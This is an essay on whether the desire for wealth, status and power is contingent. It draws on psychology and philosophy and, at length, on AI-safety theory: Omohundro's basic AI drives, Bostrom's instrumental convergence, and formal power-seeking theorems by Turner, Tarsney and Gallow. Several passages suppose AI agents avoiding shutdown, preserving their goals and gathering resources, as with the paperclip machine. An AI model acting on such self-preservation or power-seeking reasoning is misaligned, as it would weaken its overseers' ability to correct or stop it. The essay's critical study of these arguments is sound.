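# Whether the desire for wealth, status and power is a contingent feature of human psychology

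## What it means to call a goal contingent

To call the desire for wealth, status, fame and power contingent is to say that a thinking being could lack it. This definition doesn't specify what sort of being could lack it, or what would have to be different about that being. Many people go on wanting these things after they have enough to live on. A dentist who owns her house outright, for example, may still take on extra patients for the money. Philosophers, psychologists and anthropologists disagree about where such desires come from. Any being that thinks and pursues ends might have them, or only creatures with an evolutionary past like ours, or only people who grew up in a certain kind of society. Researchers in artificial intelligence have joined the dispute because the answer bears on what a machine with goals would want.

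In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper about the motives of artificial minds, Bostrom (2012) notes in passing that people usually seek resources far beyond their basic biological needs. He thinks they do this partly for comfort, but that much of the accumulation has social aims such as status, mates and influence. If he is right, some people who seem to want money really want respect, so it helps to distinguish wealth, status and power first.

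### Wealth, status, fame and power

Wealth is a stock of goods or money that its owner can use or exchange. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015), a review of the psychological literature, defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that a person receives from others. Under this definition, people grant status to someone who seems able and willing to help them reach their own goals. A person's status can differ between groups, so a woman can have high status at work and low status in her family. A person is famous when many strangers know and admire them.

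Power needs two definitions. In social science it means control over what others get or do. Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie (2025), in *Redefining power in social psychology*, give the dominant version in their field as asymmetric control over valued resources, which can be money and food but also friendship or information. In decision theory, power is the ability to bring about many different outcomes, and other people need not come into it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes this exact. Take an agent at a fork, where each path $t$ leads to further choices. Write $\mathcal{L}(t)$ for the set of all probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could still bring about after taking path $t$. On the simplest of his definitions, path $t_i$ gives at least as much power as path $t_j$ when

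$$\mathcal{L}(t_j) \subseteq \mathcal{L}(t_i),$$

that is, when everything the agent could do after $t_j$ it could also do after $t_i$.

A castaway who finds an axe gains power in the decision-theoretic sense of having more options, but not in the social sense, since there is nobody else on the island to control. An argument that every agent has reason to want more options therefore does not show that every agent has reason to want subordinates, and the desire for social power could still be contingent.

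The four goods often go together. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2022) note that power and status tend to rise and fall with each other, and with social class. But they also come apart. In Edo, the city that is now Tokyo, the hereditary chief of the outcasts bore the title Danzaemon. Groemer (2001) describes outcast status in this period as something that people acquired by birth and could hardly escape, with taboos about pollution to reinforce it. The chiefs were outcasts themselves. Yet they supplied the samurai with material for armour, and the magazine Tokyo Weekender puts their fortune at its height at around 50,000 koku, a measure of rice, when a domain of 10,000 koku was enough to make a man a feudal lord. (Within his own community the Danzaemon had plenty of authority. It was the rest of society that looked down on him.)

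Francis of Assisi had status without wealth. He gave up a cloth merchant's fortune, begged for his food, and had thousands of followers before he died. Edgar Allan Poe became famous across the United States with "The Raven" in 1845 but stayed poor. As an example of power without status, Anderson and colleagues describe a supervisor who got his job through nepotism. His staff obey him because he can fire them, but they do not respect him. A feared police chief is in the same position on a larger scale. Such people seem to be more common in some places than in others. Bettache and colleagues report a study of more than 18,000 people in 70 cultures in which the link between holding a powerful position and enjoying status varied dramatically.

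These distinctions affect how one reads the evidence. Several studies have found that income and power only weakly predict how satisfied people are with their lives, which might suggest that humans have no deep need for status. Anderson and colleagues reply that these studies did not measure status, since neither income nor power is the same thing as status. The reply is fair, but it also implies that good evidence for a basic desire for respect is not evidence for a basic desire for money or command.

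### Final and instrumental goals

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps the agent get something else. In *Wrong Desires*, the philosopher Mortimer Adler (2011) applies this distinction to the biblical saying that the love of money is the root of all evil. He takes the mistake to be treating money as an end rather than as a useful means. Adler is judging how people ought to live, but the distinction also helps describe how they actually live.

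Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a person wants something as a means or for its own sake. Two colleagues each save half their salary, one to buy a house and the other because he likes to watch the total rise. If both were given a house, the first should stop saving and the second should carry on. But someone who keeps saving with no purchase in mind may still want money only as a means, in case of unexpected trouble. A person can also want money both as a means and for its own sake.

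That something is useful also doesn't show that people feel a desire for it. Bostrom points out that filing a tax return serves nearly everyone's ends in a modern society, yet nobody would say a typical human has a drive to file one. Many people plainly do feel drawn to applause and promotion. So even proof that status is useful would not fully explain why people desire it.

In the same paper, Bostrom formulates the orthogonality thesis, which states that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what it could ultimately want. For example, a brilliant mind could care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. He allows a few exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are likely or easy to build.

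The systems theorist Francis Heylighen objects in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that a mind without a large stock of values to mark what is relevant would face more possible plans than any computer could search. Intelligence in the real world therefore needs values. He holds that language models, AI systems that learn to predict text and then usually undergo further training to follow instructions, have absorbed human values together with human knowledge. His argument concerns minds that could actually run, so it does little to challenge Bostrom's claim about what is merely possible. Heylighen also denies that language models have any drive of their own toward dominance or resources, and he and Bostrom agree that intelligence by itself does not bring a final desire for power. Whether a system that absorbs human values would also absorb the love of rank is a separate question.

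### Four senses of "contingent"

The word "contingent" can carry at least four different claims about a goal, and each calls for its own evidence.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent for agents: some agent could lack the goal | A capable agent of any kind that pursues its ends well and never seeks the goal | A proof that any set of ends gives a reason to seek it, or that pursuing ends already includes seeking it |
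| Contingent on evolution: a species with another history could lack it | Intelligent animals with a different way of life and no trace of the desire | The same desire in lineages that came to it separately |
| Contingent on culture: a society could lack it | A society whose members do not seek it even when nothing stops them | The desire in every society on record, including those that punish people for showing it |
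| Contingent on the individual: a person could lack it | Healthy people who have the chance to pursue it and do not care to | Distress in nearly everyone who loses it, whatever they claim to want |

The claims are logically connected. A person is an agent, so one convincing case of a capable person with no interest in rank would show that the goal is contingent for agents too. Conversely, if every agent must want power, then so must every person in every society. A single counterexample would therefore refute the claim about every agent. Tarsney and Bostrom write instead about what *most* agents, or agents with a wide range of final goals, would have reason to want, and one exception does little to weaken a claim about most agents.

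Each row also applies separately to final goals and instrumental ones. A nun who doesn't value money for its own sake may still need to raise some for the convent roof.

Real cases rarely fit the table cleanly. Francis of Assisi looks like good evidence that the desire for wealth is contingent on the individual. His case is less useful for judging the desire for status, because giving up his money brought him a great deal of status and nobody can now tell how much that mattered to him. A society without chiefs or rich men is also hard to interpret. Its members may not want to be chiefs, or they may want to be but prevent one another from succeeding.

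### Three positions

The first position is that the desire for wealth, status and power follows from agency. Any being that has ends and chooses sensible means to them has reason to want money and control over events, whatever its ends are, because money buys help with most projects and control helps with nearly all of them. If the being lives among others, it also has reason to want a good reputation, which will make them more willing to cooperate. AI researchers call this claim instrumental convergence. The position is attractive because it needs no special facts about humans and explains why the desire has no obvious stopping point, since more money or influence would usually serve some further end. In a bolder version, the argument doesn't depend on usefulness, because to pursue ends at all is already to want control over what happens. Tarsney defends a formal version of the argument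 from usefulness. He finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it always allows one to predict what an agent will do.

On the biological view, the desire for wealth, status and power is part of human nature and came from natural selection. Heylighen describes the general mechanism. An animal spits out a bitter berry without working out that it may be poisonous. Its sense of taste substitutes for natural selection by rejecting the berry before any poison can kill the animal. A desire for status could work the same way. If ancestors with high status got better access to food and mates, their descendants would come to want status for itself, even where it gains them nothing. That would explain why people feel drawn to status in a way they are not drawn to filing tax returns. Anderson and colleagues conclude from their review that the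 desire for status is fundamental, since people's well-being and health appear to depend on the respect they receive, across cultures, ages and personalities.

Not all psychologists accept this, and several well-known lists of basic human motives leave status out. A desire can also be universal without being innate, as Anderson and colleagues partly acknowledge. They observe that status differences seem to emerge in all human groups, and that people at the top get more influence and better access to scarce goods. They say these conditions alone would probably produce a widespread desire for status, even if one sets evolution aside. So a universal desire for respect fits the biological view, but it could also arise because people everywhere notice that respect brings benefits. The biological case is also limited, because their review deliberately leaves out dominance, meaning rank gained through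 fear, and they remark that few scholars, if any, have proposed a basic human need for it.

Defenders of the cultural position start from the variety of what people pursue. Nobody wanted to be a film star before there were films, or a billionaire before there was money. On this view, humans are born with at most a readiness to want whatever the people around them reward. Bettache and colleagues, who take this argument furthest for power, describe two studies with more than 600 Black Americans, who located their group's power partly in resilience, solidarity and the capacity to resist, as well as in control over resources. If "power" covers such different goods, it is doubtful that all humans could share a single desire for it. *Self- and Other-Orientation in High Rank*, a review of research on culture and hierarchy, reports that the psychologist Geert Hofstede surveyed more than 100,000 IBM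 employees, at first in 40 countries, and found systematic cultural differences in how far people expect and accept inequalities of rank.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem on the question of who wants what, because accepting a hierarchy is different from wanting to climb it. An employee who would never contradict his boss may still badly want the boss's job. And a finding that groups understand power differently does not show that any of them is indifferent to it. Supporting the cultural position would require evidence of a society in which the desire itself is missing.

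The three positions can be combined, because they partly answer different questions. For example, humans in every society like sweet things, so the taste does not depend on culture. Cats, however, cannot taste sweetness, and they hunt well without it. The liking is universal among humans and still contingent on evolution, and therefore contingent for agents. The desire for status could be the same. Bostrom suggests this when he grants that an alien from an intelligent social species might care about its reputation, while an artificial mind need not care about such things for their own sake. Evidence about humans, from however many societies, therefore cannot show that every agent would share a human goal.

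Agency and biology can also explain different parts of one desire. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes roughly this distinction. Early humans who kept working toward a sharper axe or a popular friend did better than those who sat idle, so it was no fluke that humans ended up pursuing their desires doggedly, though the particular way they desire things was perhaps a fluke. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, pursued winning positions without anything like a human passion for the game.

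A desire for respect could be common to all humans even if what earns it varies with a group's culture. Anderson and colleagues note that athletic ability earns respect in a sports team and much less in a team of engineers. The four goods also need not share one explanation. Wealth is the easiest to derive from agency because it can be stored and used for almost any purpose. The biological case is best developed for respect, and fame among strangers depends heavily on having some way to reach them.

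## Wealth, status and power as means to almost any end

The idea that everyone has reason to want power, whatever else they want, is much older than artificial intelligence. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as his present means to obtain some future good. He counted riches, friends and reputation as power, along with strength and prudence. On this definition, anyone who expects to want something in the future has a reason to want power now.

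Hobbes also thought that this desire ends only with death, and he explained it mainly by insecurity rather than greed. A man with a moderate amount of power can't be sure of keeping it unless he acquires more. For example, a farmer with one good field worries about a neighbour with ten armed sons, so he hires guards, and then he needs a second field to pay them. Hobbes adds that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires, which forces others to expand too, including people who would have been happy with modest holdings. Without the threatening neighbour, the farmer would still want enough means for his plans, but he would have no reason to want ever more.

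John Rawls used the argument for a different purpose in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, or even what they would want out of life. He argued that they could still prefer more of some goods to less, because those goods are normally useful whatever a person's plan of life turns out to be. These "primary goods" include rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Self-respect comes closest to status, but Rawls meant the standing of an equal citizen, not rank above other people.

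Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods do not serve all ways of life equally well. Money and personal liberty greatly help someone who wants to build a business or collect paintings, but they do much less for someone whose idea of a good life needs a particular kind of community, such as a village that shares its work and worship. Rawls's partial answer was that nobody has to accept more than he wants. A monk can turn down his share of the national income, but he may still find it hard to live simply in a country organised around getting rich. Rawls later based his list on what people need as free and equal citizens, rather than on what every rational person wants. That makes the list easier to defend, but it is no longer a claim about all agents.

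### Omohundro and Bostrom

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied similar reasoning to machines. He argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would have reasons to keep itself running, preserve its current goals and gather resources. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives", meaning that they will be present unless the designers deliberately counteract them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) illustrates the idea with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine predicts that its destruction would lead to fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to avoid being destroyed, even though nobody designed it to fear death.

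Bostrom turned this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He calls an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals, and he proposes five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. Resources are the closest of these to wealth, and the list does not include status, fame or command over others.

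Bostrom attaches conditions to most of the five goals. Better thinking has drawbacks, for example, and an agent with access to good advice may not need much intelligence of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that lacks easy ways to gather resources, or to turn them into something useful, may do better to use what it already has. Bostrom's claim is about what would usually help, and how strongly it applies to a particular agent depends on what that agent would have to give up.

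### A worked example

A traveller at a country station has a choice of two trains. One runs to the coast and goes no further. The other runs to a junction, or hub, where she can pick any of three onward trains to three different towns. An observer who knows nothing about her tastes gives each of the four places a value by drawing a number at random between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Call the coast's value $A$ and the towns' values $B$, $C$ and $D$. The hub is the better choice when at least one town beats the coast. Since each of the four places is equally likely to be her favourite,

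$$P(\max(B,C,D) > A) = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

If the hub leads to $n$ towns, the chance that it is the better choice is $n/(n+1)$, so a hub with nine onward trains would be better nine times in ten. The observer can therefore predict with fair confidence that she will take the train to the hub, without assuming that she likes hubs.

The hub's advantage depends entirely on her freedom to choose when she arrives. If a stationmaster assigned passengers to the onward trains by lot, the hub would be worth the average of the three towns to her, and it would be better than the coast only half the time.

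The figure also depends on how the observer distributes her possible goals:

| Assumption about the traveller | How often the hub is better |
|---|---|
| She values all four places independently, on the same scale | 75% |
| The three towns are so alike that she values them equally | 50% |
| The coast's value always falls in the upper half of the scale | 53% |
| Half of all travellers want the coast above everything, and the rest have random tastes | 37.5% |
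| The trip to the hub costs her a quarter of the scale | 50% |
| The trip to the hub costs her half of the scale | 27% |

(For a penalty $c$ between 0 and 1, the chance is $\tfrac34 - c + \tfrac{c^4}{4}$.) A modest penalty removes the hub's advantage, and so does a modest attachment to the coast. Both are common in human life. Someone who has wanted since childhood to run her parents' bakery gains little from a law degree that would open thirty careers, and the degree would take years.

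### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built a general theory on this sort of counting. Their agent moves among a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. They define the power of a state as the agent's average success from there, across the reward functions it might have, if it acts optimally for each:

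$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward of the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when the agent cares about the distant future. If the traveller stays for good at whichever of the four places at the station they reach, the hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random draws, and the coast has a power of 1/2.

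Their main argument uses symmetry. Any ranking of the four places that puts the coast first becomes one that favours the hub if the coast's value is swapped with a town's. There are three towns, so each ranking that favours the coast has three counterparts that favour the hub. Of the 24 possible rankings, 6 put the coast first and 18 put a town first. Turner and colleagues prove that a similar swap works wherever one branch of an environment contains a relabelled copy of another and the agent has no other way into either branch. If the states are relabelled in every possible way, then for any initial probabilities over the agent's goals, at least as many of the resulting sets of probabilities favour the larger branch as the smaller. In many of these environments shutdown is a single state with no exit, so most reward functions, in this sense, favour staying on.

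"Most" here refers to a count of relabellings, so it doesn't determine what an agent with a known goal will do. If the reward comes entirely from the first state of the smaller branch, the agent goes there with certainty, as Turner and colleagues point out. An action that leads to more power also isn't always more likely to be the best one. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, yet the action with more power is optimal only a third of the time. The same numbers arise on a railway whose hub serves three towns when a faster train already serves two of them. The hub offers more destinations, but it is the slower route to two of them, so the traveller has a reason to change there only if her favourite is the third town.

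The result also depends on how one divides the world into options. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each of the other branches, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going there. Likewise, in the station example, if the observer counts the coast as five different hotels and values each independently, the hub's chance falls from three quarters to three eighths.

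The hotels are probably much alike, and any sensible traveller would probably value them about equally. But we can say this only because we know something about what travellers care about, and the counting argument was attractive because it seemed to work without such knowledge. Thorstad makes a similar point about morality. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most of these options are bad, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to choose a bad one.

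### Resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model resources directly, whereas Turner and colleagues count options and leave out stocks of goods. Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions. At each step an agent allocates resources to the regions, acts in each of them, and receives whatever resources its actions produce. It tries to maximize the sum of the values it gives to the regions in the final state of the universe.

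Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in one region, and could run a project there that returns at least the resources it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the project fits with the agent's best plan elsewhere, then at least one best plan extracts resources from that region. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources, every best plan extracts some. Even an agent that cares about the region will disturb it if it would lose at most 2 units of value by doing so and the resources would bring more than 2 extra units elsewhere.

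They also give a toy example, the Bit Universe, whose regions consist of zeros and ones. The agent likes ones in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, which permanently ruins the bit, and it can spend a unit of energy to turn a zero into a one. If the regions it cares about have enough zeros to turn into ones, the agent burns every bit, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about.

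These results are weaker evidence about agents in general than they look, because the assumptions already contain much of the conclusion. In the model, extra resources can only add to what an agent can do and never harm it. This resembles Rawls's remark that nobody has to take more than he wants. Real wealth, however, needs guarding, and Hobbes thought that riches without generosity expose their owner to envy and give him no protection. The agent also finds the best plan without error and is not part of the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge both idealisations and say that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial.

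Thorstad adds that the results about indifferent agents are unsurprising. For example, he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans, and he grinds them every morning. What agents that do care will do depends on how much weight they give to each region, which the theorems don't specify. A forester who loves an old wood, for instance, may leave the timber standing even though he could use the money.

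### When options cannot be ranked

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions. His "random agent" faces a tree of choices and chance events, and it could have any goals, except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Each outcome has the same prior chance of being the one it likes. He proves that if one path leaves open everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to take the path with more options. It isn't certain to, because the additional options may not interest it.

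Tarsney gets certainty from a stronger notion of power. Suppose one path lets the agent reach any outcome it might aim at with a somewhat higher probability than the other path does. Then practically every agent that prefers any outcome to any other will take that path, even at some small risk. This may be the closest thing there is to a proof that any agent would want wealth, since more money or energy might raise the chances of almost any project. But Tarsney says that treating money this way takes quite a bit of idealisation, and that real choices rarely have this form. A promotion, for example, brings money and authority but leaves fewer free evenings.

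When each of two paths closes off something the other leaves open, there may be no answer to which gives more power. Tarsney's proof of this can be illustrated with four outcomes and an agent that can have either a veto or a boost. The veto rules out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The boost raises one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is fully content with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth should take the veto, which guarantees a good outcome, while the boost leaves a 1 in 6 chance of the bad one. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the boost, which succeeds half the time, compared with a third of the time for the veto.

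Neither agent has made a mistake, and counting more carefully won't show which ability is greater. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents will choose when their goals are unknown. People who want wealth differ in much the same way. A contented pensioner may want insurance against a few disasters, while an inventor with one obsession may want a large sum now and care little about the risk of ruin, and neither would trade with the other.

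The prediction becomes stronger as the power available approaches absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would not need to weigh one limited ability against another. Tarsney thinks most agents with a good chance of such power would find it tempting, unless it required a very large sacrifice or their prospects were already excellent. No human has ever had such power. Others can resist even the most powerful people, who also give up options such as a quiet private life.

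### Having a use for something and pursuing it

Bostrom's definition moves from the claim that something would be useful to the claim that agents will probably pursue it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks that the second claim often doesn't follow from the first. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he would rather have the time it would take and he would probably fail anyway. Thorstad makes the same point about robbing a bank. He has plenty of uses for the money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

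Gallow asks what an agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random. In his model, unlike many earlier ones, the agent can care about how it gets a result as well as the result itself. He considers this more realistic, because a machine that loves calculating the digits of pi might prefer not to take time off to gather resources. He finds that in a single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more actions, or several choices in a row, he finds three biases.

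One bias favours actions that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over many possible results, so it usually lies near the middle of the scale. A sure result is more often very good or very bad, so it is more often the best of several options. In one of Gallow's illustrations, three actions differ only in how much they leave to chance, and the agent chooses them about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of the time, which is a small difference.

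He also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires, at least in many simple decisions. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose freely between two prizes, or change them and be certain to take the first prize. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its desires. If the agent cares about its own desires as well as the prizes, and all the values are random and independent, it keeps its desires two times in three.

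The third bias is towards having more choices later. Gallow imagines a game that offers a new prize each day and ends when the agent takes one. If there are ten prizes, an agent with random desires will pass up the first prize nine times in ten, because its favourite is probably among the other nine.

None of these is a general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that the option that leaves an agent more choices can also endanger its survival. At each turn the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play, with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play on the first turn, because far more of the available plans begin that way. Nobody should expect a person to behave like this, because people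 already want to live, so their desires are not random.

Tarsney reaches a result more favourable to survival by assuming that a living agent could bring about whatever would follow its death just by doing nothing. The two results don't contradict each other, because Gallow's agent may prefer one history to another even when both end in the same state. So a seemingly technical choice about what goals can be about changes which means count as convergent. Gallow's choice seems better for human beings, because most people care how they get their money. To them, a fortune earned by teaching is a different outcome from the same fortune gained by extortion.

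### Each good separately

Wealth is the most plausible of the three as a means to almost any end, but much of its usefulness comes from goods rather than money. A castaway can eat or plant a sack of grain but has little use for a sack of banknotes. Money is a means only where other people accept it, as holders of Confederate dollars found out at the end of the American Civil War. This is also why writers on AI usually discuss matter, energy and computing power rather than money. The agent modelled by Benson-Tilsen and Soares trades only as long as trade brings it more than taking things by force would, so an agent strong enough to take what it wanted would not need money. The desire for money, as distinct from the desire for resources, is therefore contingent on living among others from whom it is easier to buy things than to take them by force.

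Status depends even more on other people, because it consists of their respect and deference. These help with some aims but not others. A surgeon whose patients trust her can treat them sooner, and a scientist whom colleagues admire will find it easier to raise money for the next experiment, but a burglar does better if nobody notices him. Many ordinary projects need only a reputation for reliability. A grocer's customers must believe that his scales are honest, but whether they also look up to him makes little difference to his trade. The argument from usefulness thus supports wanting a good enough reputation among the people one deals with, but gives little support to wanting to rank above them.

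Fame is useful for even fewer ends. It helps people who need strangers to buy their tickets, read their books or vote for them. A research chemist with a secure post and a small circle of collaborators can do without it, and she would lose some privacy if she became famous. Fame seems unlikely to be a convergent goal for agents in general, since an audience would not help them achieve many final goals.

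Social power, or control over other people, is useful for ends that need many people's help or that others would try to prevent. But being able to bring about many outcomes does not always require controlling anyone against their will. Tarsney gives the example of friends who order a pizza together and are all so meek that whoever suggests a topping gets it. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. When people want different things and won't give way, one person can gain power only if another loses some. Control over others is therefore useful to an agent with rivals, but no argument from agency alone shows that every agent will have rivals.

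Means also tend to lose their value once the end is achieved. A father who saves for his daughter's operation no longer needs the fund for that purpose once she has recovered. If his standing with the hospital's donors helped to pay for the operation, he can let that lapse too. Bostrom describes an exception. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources after making them so that it can keep rechecking the count, because it could never be completely certain. But he adds that this happens only if acquiring extra resources has no relevant drawback for the agent and it has no better use for its efforts. People face drawbacks and have other uses for their time, so the father will at some point stop checking that his daughter has recovered.

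Usefulness therefore only partly explains why some people never stop accumulating. It explains the behavior of people with open-ended goals, such as curing as many cases of malaria as possible, people in Hobbes's situation, who must keep accumulating because their rivals do, and people who fear a bad year. It does not explain why a man with no large projects, no rivals and no serious fears still wants a second hundred million.

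### Why usefulness does not produce a final desire

None of the theorems gives the agent a desire for power as such. In Turner and colleagues' formula, the power of a state comes entirely from the rewards the agent can reach from it. An agent that was indifferent between all outcomes would gain nothing from being able to choose among them.

The statistics also do not establish anyone's motives. The three-in-four figure at the station reflects an observer's ignorance, but the traveller knows where she wants to go. If it is the first of the three towns, she takes the train to the hub because it is on her way, and she would not mind if the railway closed the other two lines. Such travellers, as a group, strongly tend to go where the options are, even though none of them wants options. Thorstad makes the related point about Turner and colleagues' theorem that an agent acts on the goals it has,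 or on its own uncertainty about them, and that how someone could have relabelled those goals does not affect its decision.

The case is different if the traveller will discover her tastes only when she arrives. With values drawn as before, she can expect 3/4 from the hub and 1/2 from the coast, so she will always take the train to the hub, and would give up as much as a quarter of the scale to do so. People are often in this position. Few know at twenty what they will want at fifty, so it makes sense to save. The traveller does want options here, but only because of what she might later choose. If someone could tell her now which town she will prefer, the lines to the other two would lose their value for her. A person who wanted options as a final goal would still give something up to keep those lines open.

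Instrumental reasoning gives an agent some reason to avoid coming to want power for its own sake, because one of Bostrom's convergent goals is keeping one's final goals as they are. Someone whose only aim is to protect a forest can see that if she came to love money for itself, she might one day sell the trees. As long as money is only a means for her, she will spend all of it on the forest if the forest needs it. Instrumental reasoning does not explain how people nevertheless come to love money for itself, which is a question about learning and habit.

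Bostrom describes cases in which an agent has an instrumental reason to adopt a new final goal. If others can inspect its goals, for example, it might make keeping its promises a final goal so that they trust it enough to make deals they would otherwise refuse. An agent would seldom have this reason to adopt a final desire for power, because potential partners would be right to be wary of an agent that wanted power over them for its own sake. Adopting a final goal in this way also requires an ability to change one's own goals and prove the change to others, which humans have only to a small degree.

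Hobbes's account has the same gap. His definition of power explains why the farmer wants a second field, but not why some people take pleasure in conquest beyond what their safety requires. Hobbes observed that such people exist and argued that everyone else has reason to fear them.

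## Whether being an agent already involves wanting power or recognition

If power is only a means, an agent with no use for it can do without it. A stronger claim is that wanting power is part of what it is to act, so any being that acts already wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* surveys a family of theories that start from what makes something an action and separate full-fledged action from mere behaviour. Jumping into a lake is an action, for example, but slipping and falling in is not. If aiming at power were part of what makes the jump an action, no agent could lack that aim.

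Friedrich Nietzsche, as the philosopher Paul Katsafanas reconstructs him, offers the best-developed argument that being an agent already involves wanting power. The nearest equivalent for respect is G. W. F. Hegel's claim that nobody can be fully conscious of himself without recognition from someone else.

### Nietzsche's will to power

Nietzsche wrote in the 1880s that all purposes are expressions of a "will to power". In *The Problem of Normative Authority in Kant, Hegel, and Nietzsche*, Katsafanas argues that to will power, in Nietzsche's sense, is to seek resistance to one's ends and to overcome it, rather than to wish to rule other people, as the phrase suggests. A marathon runner, for example, chooses to run 26 miles rather than 26 feet because 26 miles is hard, but she doesn't try to run 200 miles, because she wants to finish. Chess players likewise tend to look for opponents of about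 their own strength or a little better.

Nobody can pursue power in this sense by itself. The runner has to aim at the finishing line, and she wills power through the way she tries to get there. Katsafanas therefore calls power a higher-order aim. His argument that all human action has this aim goes roughly as follows:

1. A drive is a disposition to engage in some kind of activity, rather than to reach a particular result.
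2. Engaging in an activity involves continually overcoming the resistances to it.
3. An action that comes from a drive therefore aims at meeting and overcoming resistance, in addition to its particular goal.
4. All human actions come from drives.
5. All human actions therefore aim at power.

The first premise distinguishes drives from many ordinary desires. A desire for a sandwich ends when one has eaten the sandwich, but an aggressive man who wins a quarrel soon finds another, because quarreling is what he is disposed to do. A drive also affects how things look and feel to the person who has it. The aggressive man may hear an insult in a harmless remark, which gives him an occasion to quarrel. *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology* (Katsafanas 2013) uses this effect to distinguish a drive from a mere habit, such as scratching one's head while thinking.

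Nietzsche also wrote that every drive is "a kind of lust to rule", and some commentators conclude that he saw drives as little agents inside the person. Katsafanas objects that this would explain one agent by assuming several more. Whether or not Nietzsche saw drives as agents, the remark is about how a person's drives compete, so it isn't evidence that the person wants to rule anybody.

The second premise concerns resistance. A painter would have nothing to do if the canvas filled itself at the first touch of the brush, so someone with a drive to paint needs some difficulty to work against. But needing difficulty may not mean that she aims at it, and critics have focused on this step.

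Katsafanas acknowledges that people can aim at power without knowing it, that they often do so half-heartedly, and that the aim has only a minor influence on most of what they do. He thinks the aim matters because it is always present and so gradually shapes a life. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't follow that people will be ambitious.

### Why this is neither wealth nor rule over others

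Wealth mostly removes resistance. A rich mountaineer could pay for a helicopter to the summit, but then she would have nothing to overcome. Power in the decision-theoretic sense does the same. Nothing would resist an agent with the absolute power that Tarsney imagines, so it would have no power in Nietzsche's sense. Nietzsche also held that the will to power often leads living things to risk their own survival, which is one of Bostrom's convergent goals.

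Ruling others is one way to meet resistance, since people resist being ruled, and the argument doesn't exclude it. But a mathematician can get as much resistance as she wants from a difficult theorem, so the argument doesn't show that she has a reason to seek power over others.

Huddleston (2016), in *Normativity and the Will to Power*, distinguishes three things people might mean by power: overcoming obstacles, having the capacities to achieve one's goals, and the accurate feeling that one has achieved them, which he calls dominance. He thinks people often want capacities or success and merely put up with the obstacles. A pilot may have to fly through clouds to reach the airport, but he isn't aiming at the clouds. Someone who learns first aid wants to be able to treat a wound but may hope she never has to.

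### Whether every human action seeks resistance

Many ordinary actions look like counterexamples to the claim that all human action seeks resistance. Huddleston is very short-sighted, so he leaves his glasses in the same place every night so he can find them easily in the morning. When he makes coffee, he doesn't hope that the machine will be broken. He does want resistance when he uses a rowing machine, and he turns a crank to get more of it. He concludes that Nietzsche's account fits some activities well and others badly. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews called the claim about all human action "rather incredible".

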